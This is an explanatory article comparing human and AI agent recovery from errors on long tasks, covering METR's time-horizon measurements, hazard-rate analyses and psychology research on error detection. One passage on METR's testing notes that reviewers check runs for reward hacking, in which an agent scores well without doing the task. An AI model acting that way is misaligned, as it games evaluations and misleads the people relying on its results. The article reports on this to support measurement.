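# Why humans recover from mistakes over long tasks better than AI agents do

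## Errors, recovery and the measurement of long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and researchers now give them projects that would take a skilled person hours or days. People and agents rarely complete that many steps without a mistake, so success depends partly on recovery, which means noticing an error or its effects and restoring progress toward the goal.

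Some researchers have reported that success rates fall more slowly for humans than for agents as tasks get longer. One hypothesis is that people recover from their errors better, but there are other possible explanations. Experts may plan so that their errors do less damage, an agent's record of its own work may mislead it, and people usually have colleagues and tools that catch what they miss. Testing any of these explanations requires a definition of recovery and a way to measure task length.

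### An agent at work

One test problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) takes a skilled programmer 56 minutes. The programmer gets data files in JSON, a common text format for structured records, along with examples of the same data in a second format. They must infer the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them.

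Suppose the records in a slightly longer version of this task are customer orders. In the first few files, where all the orders are in dollars, an amount of 1200 comes out as 12.00. The agent concludes that amounts are in cents, writes a line that divides every amount by 100, and moves on to discounts, taxes and totals. At the point a person would reach after about an hour, the agent runs its script on the last example file and a few totals come out wrong. Those orders are in yen, which has no cents in everyday use, so the script should not have divided their amounts.

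The language model in this story only turns text into text. The software around it, the harness, runs the script, returns the wrong totals to the model, stores any notes and selects the text the model receives at each step. That text is the model's context, and it usually includes the model's own earlier steps. After an hour, the context might hold the original files, the reasoning about cents and hundreds of lines of later work. If the harness has trimmed older text to save room, the context might hold little more than a note from the first five minutes that amounts are in cents. A human programmer has memory and perhaps handwritten notes, and in an ordinary job could also ask whoever sent the files.

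### From error to repair

Recovery in this example has four stages. The error is the line that divides everything by 100. Detection happens when the agent notices something is wrong, which here is an hour late because nothing in the dollar files could have revealed the error. Diagnosis means tracing the wrong totals back to that line. Repair means changing the line and whatever the agent has since built on it.

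Recovery can fail at any stage after the error. An agent that never runs the last file never detects the error. Another might see the wrong totals, blame the tax function because the numbers first look odd there, and add a special case to it. That agent has detected the error but misdiagnosed it, and the script now contains two errors. An agent with the right diagnosis can still break something else during the rewrite. People can fail in all of these ways too, so knowing that someone recovers badly is of little use without knowing at which stage.

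Kwa and colleagues sorted 63 failed runs by cause, 31 from GPT-4 1106, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 32 from o1, which OpenAI released about a year later. GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 runs and by giving up too early in 8, while o1 did so in 2 and 16 runs respectively. The drop in repeated actions may reflect progress in the later stages, since an agent that repeats a failed action has often already received evidence of the failure. But the two sets of failures are hard to compare, because o1 solved more of the tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it leaves out every error that either model repaired in a run that succeeded.

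Psychologists who study human error also distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly, as when the programmer means to divide by 100 but types 10. A mistake is a wrong intention or plan. The rule about cents is a mistake, even though the line of code carries it out correctly.

The distinction between slips and mistakes matters most for detection. Someone who has made a slip still knows what the right result would look like, so they may notice the error by glancing at the output. After a mistake, the output matches the plan, so rereading the line only confirms that it does what its author wanted. The error has to be revealed by something else, such as a file with yen in it. Many slips in software are also easy to catch, since a misspelled variable name usually stops the program within seconds, though typing 10 for 100 does not.

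Frontier agents still make mistakes in this sense. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. These observations don't show how common mistakes are relative to slips, but a harness that only reports crashes would do little about misread instructions or poorly chosen measures.

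### What repair is worth

A little arithmetic shows why recovery could matter so much on long tasks. Say each step goes wrong with chance p, and the agent or person repairs a share r of those errors. The chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error behind is then p(1 − r). If a single unrepaired error ruins the task, the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − p(1 − r))^n

With an error on one step in a hundred (p = 1%), the results look like this:

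| Share of errors repaired (r) | Success over 200 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 69 steps |
| 0.5 | 37% | 138 steps |
| 0.9 | 82% | 693 steps |

Repairing nine errors in ten lets a worker manage tasks ten times longer, and so does making a tenth as many errors. At any given task length, the success rate depends on the error rate p and the fraction of errors repaired r only through the product p(1 − r). A careful worker who repairs nothing and a sloppy one who repairs nearly everything can therefore have identical success rates at every length. Measuring recovery requires counting the errors and repairs within each attempt, because success rates alone can't distinguish these workers.

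The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step has the same p and every error the same r, and that repairs require no extra work. The last assumption is the easiest to relax. Suppose each repair forces the worker to redo c steps, each of which can also go wrong. The chance s that a step and any rework it causes end well then satisfies s = (1 − p) + p·r·s^c, and the chance of success over the whole task is s^n. With p = 1%, r = 0.9 and n = 200 as before, success falls from 82% to 80% if each repair means redoing 10 steps, and to about 46% if it means redoing 100. The worker repairs the same share of errors in both cases but does much worse when the repairs come late, as in the case of the yen.

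The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that one has not failed yet. In the simple formula this rate is constant, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Someone who finishes half of all one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. In practice, the hazard rate might fall during a task if most of the danger lies in misreading the instructions at the start, or rise if leftover errors pile up and interact.

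### How METR measures the length of a task

Steps are a poor unit for comparing people with agents, because an agent may write in one step what a person types and tests line by line. METR uses human working time instead. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up, by a factor of 30, a program that tests trading strategies. By 2026 the suite had 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

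METR first pays skilled people, called human baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR defines its length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

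Failed human attempts do not count toward a task's length. In the 2025 data, only 286 of 558 human attempts on the two suites of longer tasks succeeded.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how AI agents are tested. Staff choose a harness for the model by trying it on a small practice set, then launch six independent runs on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. A program scores each run, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task.

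METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

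Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter. The table is for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and β equal to 1 (with natural logarithms), which makes the 80% horizon four times shorter.

| Task length | METR's type of curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
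| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

So agents' success, too, falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard implies. Part of this comes from the choice of curve, since a logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of task length always eventually falls more slowly than a constant hazard would. The slower decline alone therefore doesn't show that agents recover from mistakes.

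Another part probably comes from the tasks, because tasks of equal length differ widely in how hard agents find them. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens a success curve even if the agent never corrects a mistake.

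Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

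### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people, not how long the agent can run alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could run for days on easy, separate jobs without having a long horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Horizon data are relevant to recovery because tasks like this offer many occasions for it.

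The humans in the comparison are capable but new to the work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The people who set the human baselines also worked without the help that people normally have. METR (2026) pointed out in January that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration. Any recovery in these data is therefore probably by the person or agent who made the error. The data don't show how much it helps to have a colleague who looks over the work and notices a mistake.

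### Horizons in late 2026

Horizons have grown from seconds to hours. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. METR estimated about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, it could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's horizon with the 38 hard tasks it used, although it thought the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

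METR responded on November 20, 2026, with a new round of evaluations, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment, and METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An agent doing that kind of work has no failing test to reveal a bad idea, so its errors should be harder to detect, though the result could equally reflect a shortage of good ideas.

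Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's earlier plot as four months, or eightfold growth a year. Kwa and colleagues had found a slower rate for 2019 to early 2025, with one doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). For 2024 models alone, they found a doubling time of 143 days, so the four-month figure is consistent with an acceleration already visible in their data.

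The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 16 hours could be 7 or 37.

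Some of the known biases also push horizon estimates in opposite directions. Taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, and could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Adding new tasks also slightly changes the quantity that a horizon estimates, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it enlarged the suite in January.

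Another possible bias is that stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. This would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the estimated doubling time. It would also raise human success on long tasks, making it seem to fall more slowly with task length than it does.

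## Whether human success really falls more slowly as tasks get longer

The idea that human success falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer comes largely from METR's data, which do show this pattern. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, noticed it in 2025 while testing a simple theory of how agents fail, and later analyses have mostly fitted new curves to the same runs. The slower decline has several possible causes, most of them unrelated to recovering from mistakes.

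### A half-life for each agent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The agent's 50% horizon would then be a half-life. However much of a task it had already done, it would have an even chance of getting through another stretch of that length.

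Ord based the theory on the idea that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took the theory's good fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The fit was rough, since the ratio of these is 0.25 and a constant hazard would give 0.32. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, and left a formal test to others.

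In METR's data, the success rate of human baseliners fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, that would mean 25% at three hours, about 6% at six and about 0.4% at twelve, but at twelve hours they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting subtasks they had got wrong, or that the curve might fall more slowly because it pools people of different ability.

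### Letting the hazard change

Hamilton (2026) took up the question in January with a blog post called *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how things fail over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. The scale s moves the whole curve toward longer or shorter tasks, and κ sets its shape. At κ = 1 the curve implies a constant hazard, as Ord assumes. When κ is below 1, the implied hazard falls as t grows. It drops by 19% each time t doubles if κ = 0.7, and by 35% if κ = 0.37.

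Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Stronger models had longer scales but no consistent change in κ. In February, when METR released new data, he added Claude Opus 4.5. The scales of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were now similar to the human scale, but the human κ was still lower. He took this as a sign that people correct their errors better, provided the Weibull curve is the right model.

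In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He concluded that there still seemed to be an important gap between humans and agents.

The effect of κ is easiest to see when everyone has the same median m, the task length at which success is 50%. The curve is then S(t) = 2^(−(t/m)^κ).

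| Task length | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.7 (agents) | κ = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the median | 96% | 91% | 78% |
| 1/4 of the median | 84% | 77% | 66% |
| The median | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the median | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 16 times the median | below 0.01% | 0.8% | 14% |

A low κ does not indicate greater skill. If two workers have the same median, the one with the lower κ has a flatter curve, and so is more likely to succeed on long tasks but less likely to succeed on short ones.

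The human curve gives odd results for short tasks. With a median of 90 minutes, the last column implies that skilled professionals fail a third of tasks that take about 22 minutes. Extended further, the same curve implies that they are 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. The curve can't be trusted for tasks that short. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives agents 99% horizons a twentieth as long as those from METR's type of curve, and the data can't settle which is right. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

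The 22-minute figure matters more. A single parameter has to fit both short and long tasks, so failures on short tasks lower κ just as successes on long tasks do. METR's logistic curve has the same limitation. METR pointed out in January 2026 that an agent's estimated 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on the hardest tasks. So the human κ might be low partly because people do well on long tasks and partly because something makes them fail short ones.

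### How firm the difference is

Human success falls more slowly than most agents' as tasks get longer, under both the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve fitted seven others better. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, gives human success at 16 hours as 22% on METR's logistic fit. Combined with Ord's 50% at an hour and a half, that implies a slope β of about 0.53. Agents whose 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon have steeper slopes, between 0.77 and 1.

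The evidence on Opus 4.5 conflicts. According to an addendum to that post, its slope had effectively caught up with the human one, but Hamilton's Weibull fit gave it a κ like those of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who had expected a κ closer to the human one because the model had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. He suspected there was too little data on any one model.

There is certainly little data on long tasks. *how to game the metr plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's data. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that very long tasks are scarce and that more of them rely on guesses of how long humans take. Hamilton and Ord also wrote before METR's November update, which added much longer tasks,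 according to Newsroom America.

### Flat curves without recovery

A group's success rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer even if nobody in the group ever fixes a mistake. Suppose half of a group of programmers are weak, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are strong, with a half-life of 12 hours. Each programmer's hazard is constant. As a group, they complete half of all tasks that last 1 hour and 42 minutes. At four times that length, the weak programmers almost always fail, but the strong ones still succeed about two times in three, so the group succeeds 34% of the time, slightly more than the 31% in the human column of the table.

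The group's hazard seems to fall because the people who can finish long tasks are mostly strong. Survival analysts call such hidden differences "frailty". Differences between tasks flatten agents' curves in the same way, as Ord acknowledged in a footnote. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed for differences between tasks of the same length, which changed the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

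Mixing also affects the human curve more than the agent curves. METR fits a separate curve to each agent, so an agent's curve averages only over tasks, while the human curve averages over both tasks and people. The human curve would therefore tend to be flatter even if people and agents recovered equally well.

A success curve doesn't show how much of its flatness comes from mixing. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, made this precise by separating κ from k, the shape of the hazard during a single task. The hazard rises as the task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Zhao assumed that difficulty multiplies a task's hazard and that difficulty has the same distribution at every task length. Under these assumptions, any k of at least κ can produce the same Weibull curve, and any k of at least β can produce METR's type of curve.

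Hamilton's estimate of 0.37 is therefore only a lower bound on the human k. People's risk of failure could fall, rise or stay constant as they work, and the same is true of agents. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a hazard that stayed constant over time and varied only the difficulty. The fitted κ was 0.53, below Hamilton's range for leading models.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help explain the curve, because all runs of one task share its difficulty. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, differences between tasks explain much of the curve. METR's data is close to this pattern. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

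To estimate k, Zhao looked at how often two runs of a task both succeed. With a constant hazard, doing a one-hour task twice carries as much risk as doing an equally difficult two-hour task once. The chance of two successes at one hour should then equal the chance of one success at two hours. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, so the pair of short runs corresponds to a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the pair corresponds to a longer one. In general, with S as the success curve for single runs:

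chance that both runs succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) · t)

At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds on a single run half the time, whatever the value of k. If β is 0.8, two runs both succeed 33% of the time when k is 0.8, 36% when k is 1 (a constant hazard) and 43% when k is 2.

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases of run data, the first with 170 tasks and the second with 228. Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, no 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. Failing to find a decline doesn't rule one out, and the combinations overlap heavily, so this is weaker evidence than 600 separate results would be.

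Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval lay entirely in the range of a rising hazard for all five in the older release and for nine of ten in the newer one. The median estimates correspond to a k of about 2.6 in the older release and 1.9 in the newer one. Zhao also reports that *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review, independently found k above 1 in METR's data with a different method.

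Hamilton and Zhao started from much the same data and interpreted it in opposite ways. Zhao's method accounts for differences between tasks and Hamilton's does not, which is a good reason to prefer it. But Zhao's method also has weaknesses. For example, two runs that start together might hit the same technical fault and so have the same outcome for a reason other than difficulty, which would make k look too large.

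Zhao checked this by using only pairs of runs from different batches. All five models in the older release still showed a rising hazard, but only three of the five that could be tested in the newer one did. The results also depended on how METR had obtained the task lengths. On tasks that people had timed, three of five models in the older release and none of ten in the newer one showed a rising hazard. On tasks with only estimated times, none of six did. Zhao offers measurement error and differences in the mix of tasks as possible reasons but could not confirm either.

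The claim that agents become more likely to fail as they work is therefore shaky. The narrower claim, that METR's data give no good evidence of agents becoming less likely to fail, is much better supported, and it removes the main reason Ord had for changing his mind.

The same correction can't be made for people, because someone who has solved a task remembers the solution on a second attempt. Attempts at the same task by different people still vary with each person's ability, and METR typically has only about four such attempts per task. These data therefore don't show whether k is higher or lower for humans than for agents.

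### The first hour of a long task

These estimates also assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't test this assumption directly.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks. These results fit either a nearly constant hazard (the rate at which surviving runs fail) or a falling one. If 80% of its runs on the four-hour tasks survive the first hour and half of those fail later, the hazard is about 0.22 per hour in the first hour and 0.23 afterwards. But the longer tasks might be harder from the start because the agent has to read more code before it can do anything. If only 60% of runs survive the first hour and two thirds of those finish, the hazard falls from about 0.51 per hour to 0.14.

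The prefix assumption treats every short task as the opening of a longer one. As long as success falls with length, a single curve can fit the final results even if this assumption is false. Zhao proved that end-of-task results can contradict it only in special cases, such as when success is higher on longer tasks. Otherwise, no analysis of those results can detect a violation, so researchers would need to check whether runs are still correct at the same point in tasks of different lengths that begin the same way.

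The assumption failed in Zhao's controlled experiments, where two open models did worse on the same early steps when those steps belonged to a longer task. When it fails in this way, k looks larger than it is. The apparent rise in hazard in METR's data could mean that errors compound as the agent works, or just that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need.

The same problem affects Hamilton's interpretation of the human curve. He inferred that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. The data show that people attempting 12-hour tasks succeeded more often than a constant hazard would predict, but not when anyone failed. Hamilton uses the term "task time/difficulty" because the two are strongly correlated in METR's data.

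### The people behind the human curve

METR collected over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues describe the participants as professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The software engineers had more experience than the other two groups. Pooling results from people who vary in this way can flatten the curve of success rate against task length.

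The human baseliners' 50% horizon is about an hour and a half, shorter than GPT-5's, which is well over two hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that GPT-5 also beat the baseliners at the 80% level and fell behind them only on tasks longer than four and a half hours, the range with the fewest tasks.

Surprisingly, people with this background fail half of all 90-minute tasks, and lack of ability may not be the main reason. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says METR plays down the human success rates because baseliners had weak incentives to complete long tasks. Someone who loses interest and submits nothing counts as a failure, just like someone who submits a wrong answer.

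Abandoned attempts could bias the human curve in either direction. If people mostly abandon long tasks, the curve would be even flatter for properly motivated people, and the data understate the human advantage. If people give up at about the same rate whatever the length, abandonment makes the curve look flatter than it is, and the data overstate the advantage. Suppose 30% of attempts fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as boredom or a misread brief, and the rest face a constant hazard. Success would then be 64% at a quarter of the median length, close to the 66% in the human column. At four times the median it would be 18%, compared with 6% under a constant hazard alone and 31% in the human column.

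The definition of success may also keep the human success rate high on the longest tasks. For METR's seven eight-hour research tasks, the passing score is the average achieved by people who worked for seven to nine hours, so about half of those people would pass however difficult the task was. If the human curve includes their attempts, part of it is flat because of how the passing score was set. An agent must reach the same score, which isn't based on that agent's own average.

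Another problem is that METR relies on successful attempts to time its tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 61% of attempts on HCAST, the suite that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, and that 110 of 189 tasks had at least one successful attempt. METR acknowledges that leaving out slow people who would have finished eventually makes tasks look shorter than they are.

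Human success rates could also look too high if the human curve omits tasks that nobody solved. If people have a true success rate of 20% on some long tasks and each task gets four attempts, all four will fail on 41% of the tasks. Dropping those tasks raises the measured success rate to 34%. For short tasks with a true rate of 80%, dropping the unsolved ones changes almost nothing. The omission would therefore make the human curve flatter. It wouldn't affect the agents' curve in the same way, because tasks stay in the suite when agents fail them. The size of the effect depends on how many unsolved tasks stay in the human curve with estimated lengths.

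Errors in task length alone have a smaller effect. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which raised agents' horizons by 28–47% by accounting for failed human attempts, changes the task-length scale METR uses for both agents and people. If every task is longer by the same factor, κ stays the same for both. If the correction is larger for long tasks and follows a power law, it divides both values of κ by the same number, so the human value is still lower by the same proportion. Such corrections can't easily create or remove the difference. Having stronger baseliners on harder tasks could, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that bias.

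### Recovery and the shape of the curve

Even if the human curve really were flatter, that would not necessarily mean humans recover better. If a worker repairs a fixed share of errors as they occur, the hazard is lower but still constant, so κ stays at 1. This kind of recovery changes the scale of the curve, and Hamilton found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are similar to people in scale. An agent could therefore recover much better than its predecessors with the same κ.

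Other kinds of recovery would make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. A worker might get better at spotting errors as they learn how a system behaves, and so repair a larger share of them later in the task. Or they might go back and fix old errors, so that only recent ones remain at the end.

The second possibility has a strong effect. Suppose errors appear at random about once an hour, and each takes an hour on average to find and fix. The work succeeds if no error remains when time runs out. The chance of success on a task of t hours is then exp(−(1 − e^(−t))), which is 53% for one hour, 37% for four hours and still 37% for sixteen. Without repairs, the chance would be 37% for one hour, 2% for four and almost zero for sixteen.

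An agent of this kind would also do much more work than the task required. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of operations a task needs from the number the agent performs, since repeated failures can turn 20 operations into 80. METR's curves measure task length in human time, so they don't show the extra 60 operations or how many errors the agent fixed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats horizons as summaries of how success varies with difficulty, not as measurements of a mechanism. Exponential and logistic curves ranked the models in that study similarly, although they imply different explanations of failure.

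The workers who keep going back to fix old errors succeed 37% of the time on tasks four times their median length, compared with 34% for the mixed group of programmers, who never fix anything.

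## The view that people detect their own errors from within

One explanation of how people find their own errors is metacognitive monitoring, which means judging one's own thinking or performance. On this view, people have a running sense of whether they have just made a mistake, even when no test has failed and no colleague has complained. An agent without this sense would learn of its errors only when something in its environment revealed them.

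Psychologists have studied people's sense of their own errors since the 1960s, and the evidence that it exists is very good. It is much less clear that the ability that lets people notice a wrong key press also lets them notice a wrong plan.

### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as memorising a list of words. The meta level holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues, changes or stops the work.

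Recovery needs both monitoring, to detect an error, and control, to act on it. An agent that writes "this total looks wrong" and then moves on to the next function has detected a possible error but done nothing about it. If an agent instead rewrites its code at fixed intervals, whatever state the code is in, its changes don't depend on whether it has found an error.

Nelson and Narens use the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student decides how well they need to know each item, studies it, and stops when they judge that they know it that well. If the judgment is wrong, the student stops too early or too late.

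People often overestimate how well they have learned something. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, college students had to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test, but they then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens suggest that people sometimes check the wrong memory. An answer they have just studied is still in short-term memory, so it seems well learned. Their preliminary results indicated that people predicted their later recall more accurately if they waited a little before judging. The students had only one study session per item, so the 49% may understate how well people judge material they return to several times.

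### Corrections without feedback

The evidence is more favourable for simple actions. Rabbitt (1966) gave people fast, repetitive tasks in which they had to choose the right response from 4 or 10 options. They corrected many of their errors without anyone pointing them out, and the corrections were 100–150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses.

Reviews disagree about how many of their own errors people can detect. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) says that Rabbitt's participants could correct 100% of their errors. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) says that people in such experiments detect most of their errors but rarely all.

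In a 2002 experiment by Rabbitt, young adults had to signal each error they noticed. They caught 79% of their errors when they had a second before the next stimulus, but only 56% when it appeared after 150 milliseconds. Signalling an error took them about 700 milliseconds, whereas correcting one took about 250. In other experiments, people corrected errors even after being told not to. Correcting a wrong key press therefore seems to be largely automatic, while reporting it takes time and attention.

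People can know the right answer a quarter of a second after giving the wrong one. Rabbitt and his colleague Vyas compared the process to a committee that sometimes announces a decision before all the votes are in, then learns from the late votes that it was wrong. They found that people correct more errors when the stimulus stays visible for longer, as we would expect if the extra time lets more votes come in.

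Detection rates like these would matter a great deal if they held in longer work. In the simple formula for unrepaired errors, p(1 − r), someone who repairs 79% of their errors can manage tasks almost five times as long as someone who repairs none, while someone who repairs 56% can manage tasks 2.3 times as long. Having a second to look back would therefore about double the length of the tasks a person can manage.

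### Brain responses to errors

In the early 1990s, two groups recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and averaged it over many repetitions. They found a brief negative voltage over the front and middle of the head when people made a wrong response. This voltage, called the error-related negativity, begins around the time of the response and peaks within about a tenth of a second. It probably depends on information inside the brain, because it starts before the person has had time to see or feel the result.

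The brain's response to an error most likely comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. According to *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1993), this response is larger when people are trying to be accurate than when they are trying to be fast.

Many of these experiments use the flanker task. The participant identifies the middle letter in a row, such as the H in SHS, and ignores the letters on either side. Under modest time pressure, people can get more than 20% of the rows with conflicting letters wrong, according to *Metacognition in human decision-making*, so researchers can collect plenty of errors in an hour.

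A slower positive voltage, the error positivity, follows between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the error. In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (2001), Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues tested which of the two brain responses accompanies noticing an error. They asked 15 students to look away from a circle that flashed on a screen. The eyes tend to jump toward a flash, and the students looked the wrong way in 19% of the analysed trials. After each trial, the students pressed a key if they thought they had looked the wrong way.

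The students noticed only about 40% of their errors, yet their eyes moved back in the right direction after 97% of them. The early negativity was about the same size for noticed and unnoticed errors, but the later positivity was much larger for noticed ones. Their next correct eye movement took longer only after a noticed error, at 349 milliseconds compared with 321 after an unnoticed error and 323 overall.

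So people can repair an error without knowing they made it. The separation between the two brain responses is less certain. Fifteen people is a small sample for showing that the early response is the same whether or not people notice the error, and the unnoticed errors were also smaller movements that the students corrected sooner. *Error awareness and the insula* describes later studies in which the early response was smaller when people were less likely to notice the error.

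The later response can also occur without a clear early one. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, gave 33 people a flanker task with three possible answers. On a third of the trials, a meaningless shape replaced the middle letter, so participants couldn't know the right answer, but they did know that the answer matching the outer letters was always wrong.

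Of the 33 participants, 21 could reliably use this rule. They reported an error 82% of the time when their answer matched the outer letters, and said they were unsure 93% of the time when they gave another answer. The errors they reported produced an error positivity but no clear early negativity.

The researchers excluded the 12 people who detected few of these errors, so the 82% figure does not represent everyone. Whether the early negativity was absent also depends on which correct trials the errors are compared with. One set showed no difference and another showed a significant one, which the researchers attribute to differences between the two sets of correct trials. Still, the experiment shows that people can tell an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Programmers do this when they notice a negative age or a total smaller than one of its parts.

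### Three accounts of the early signal

Researchers disagree about what the early negativity represents. Their accounts also suggest different ways to build a machine that detects its own errors.

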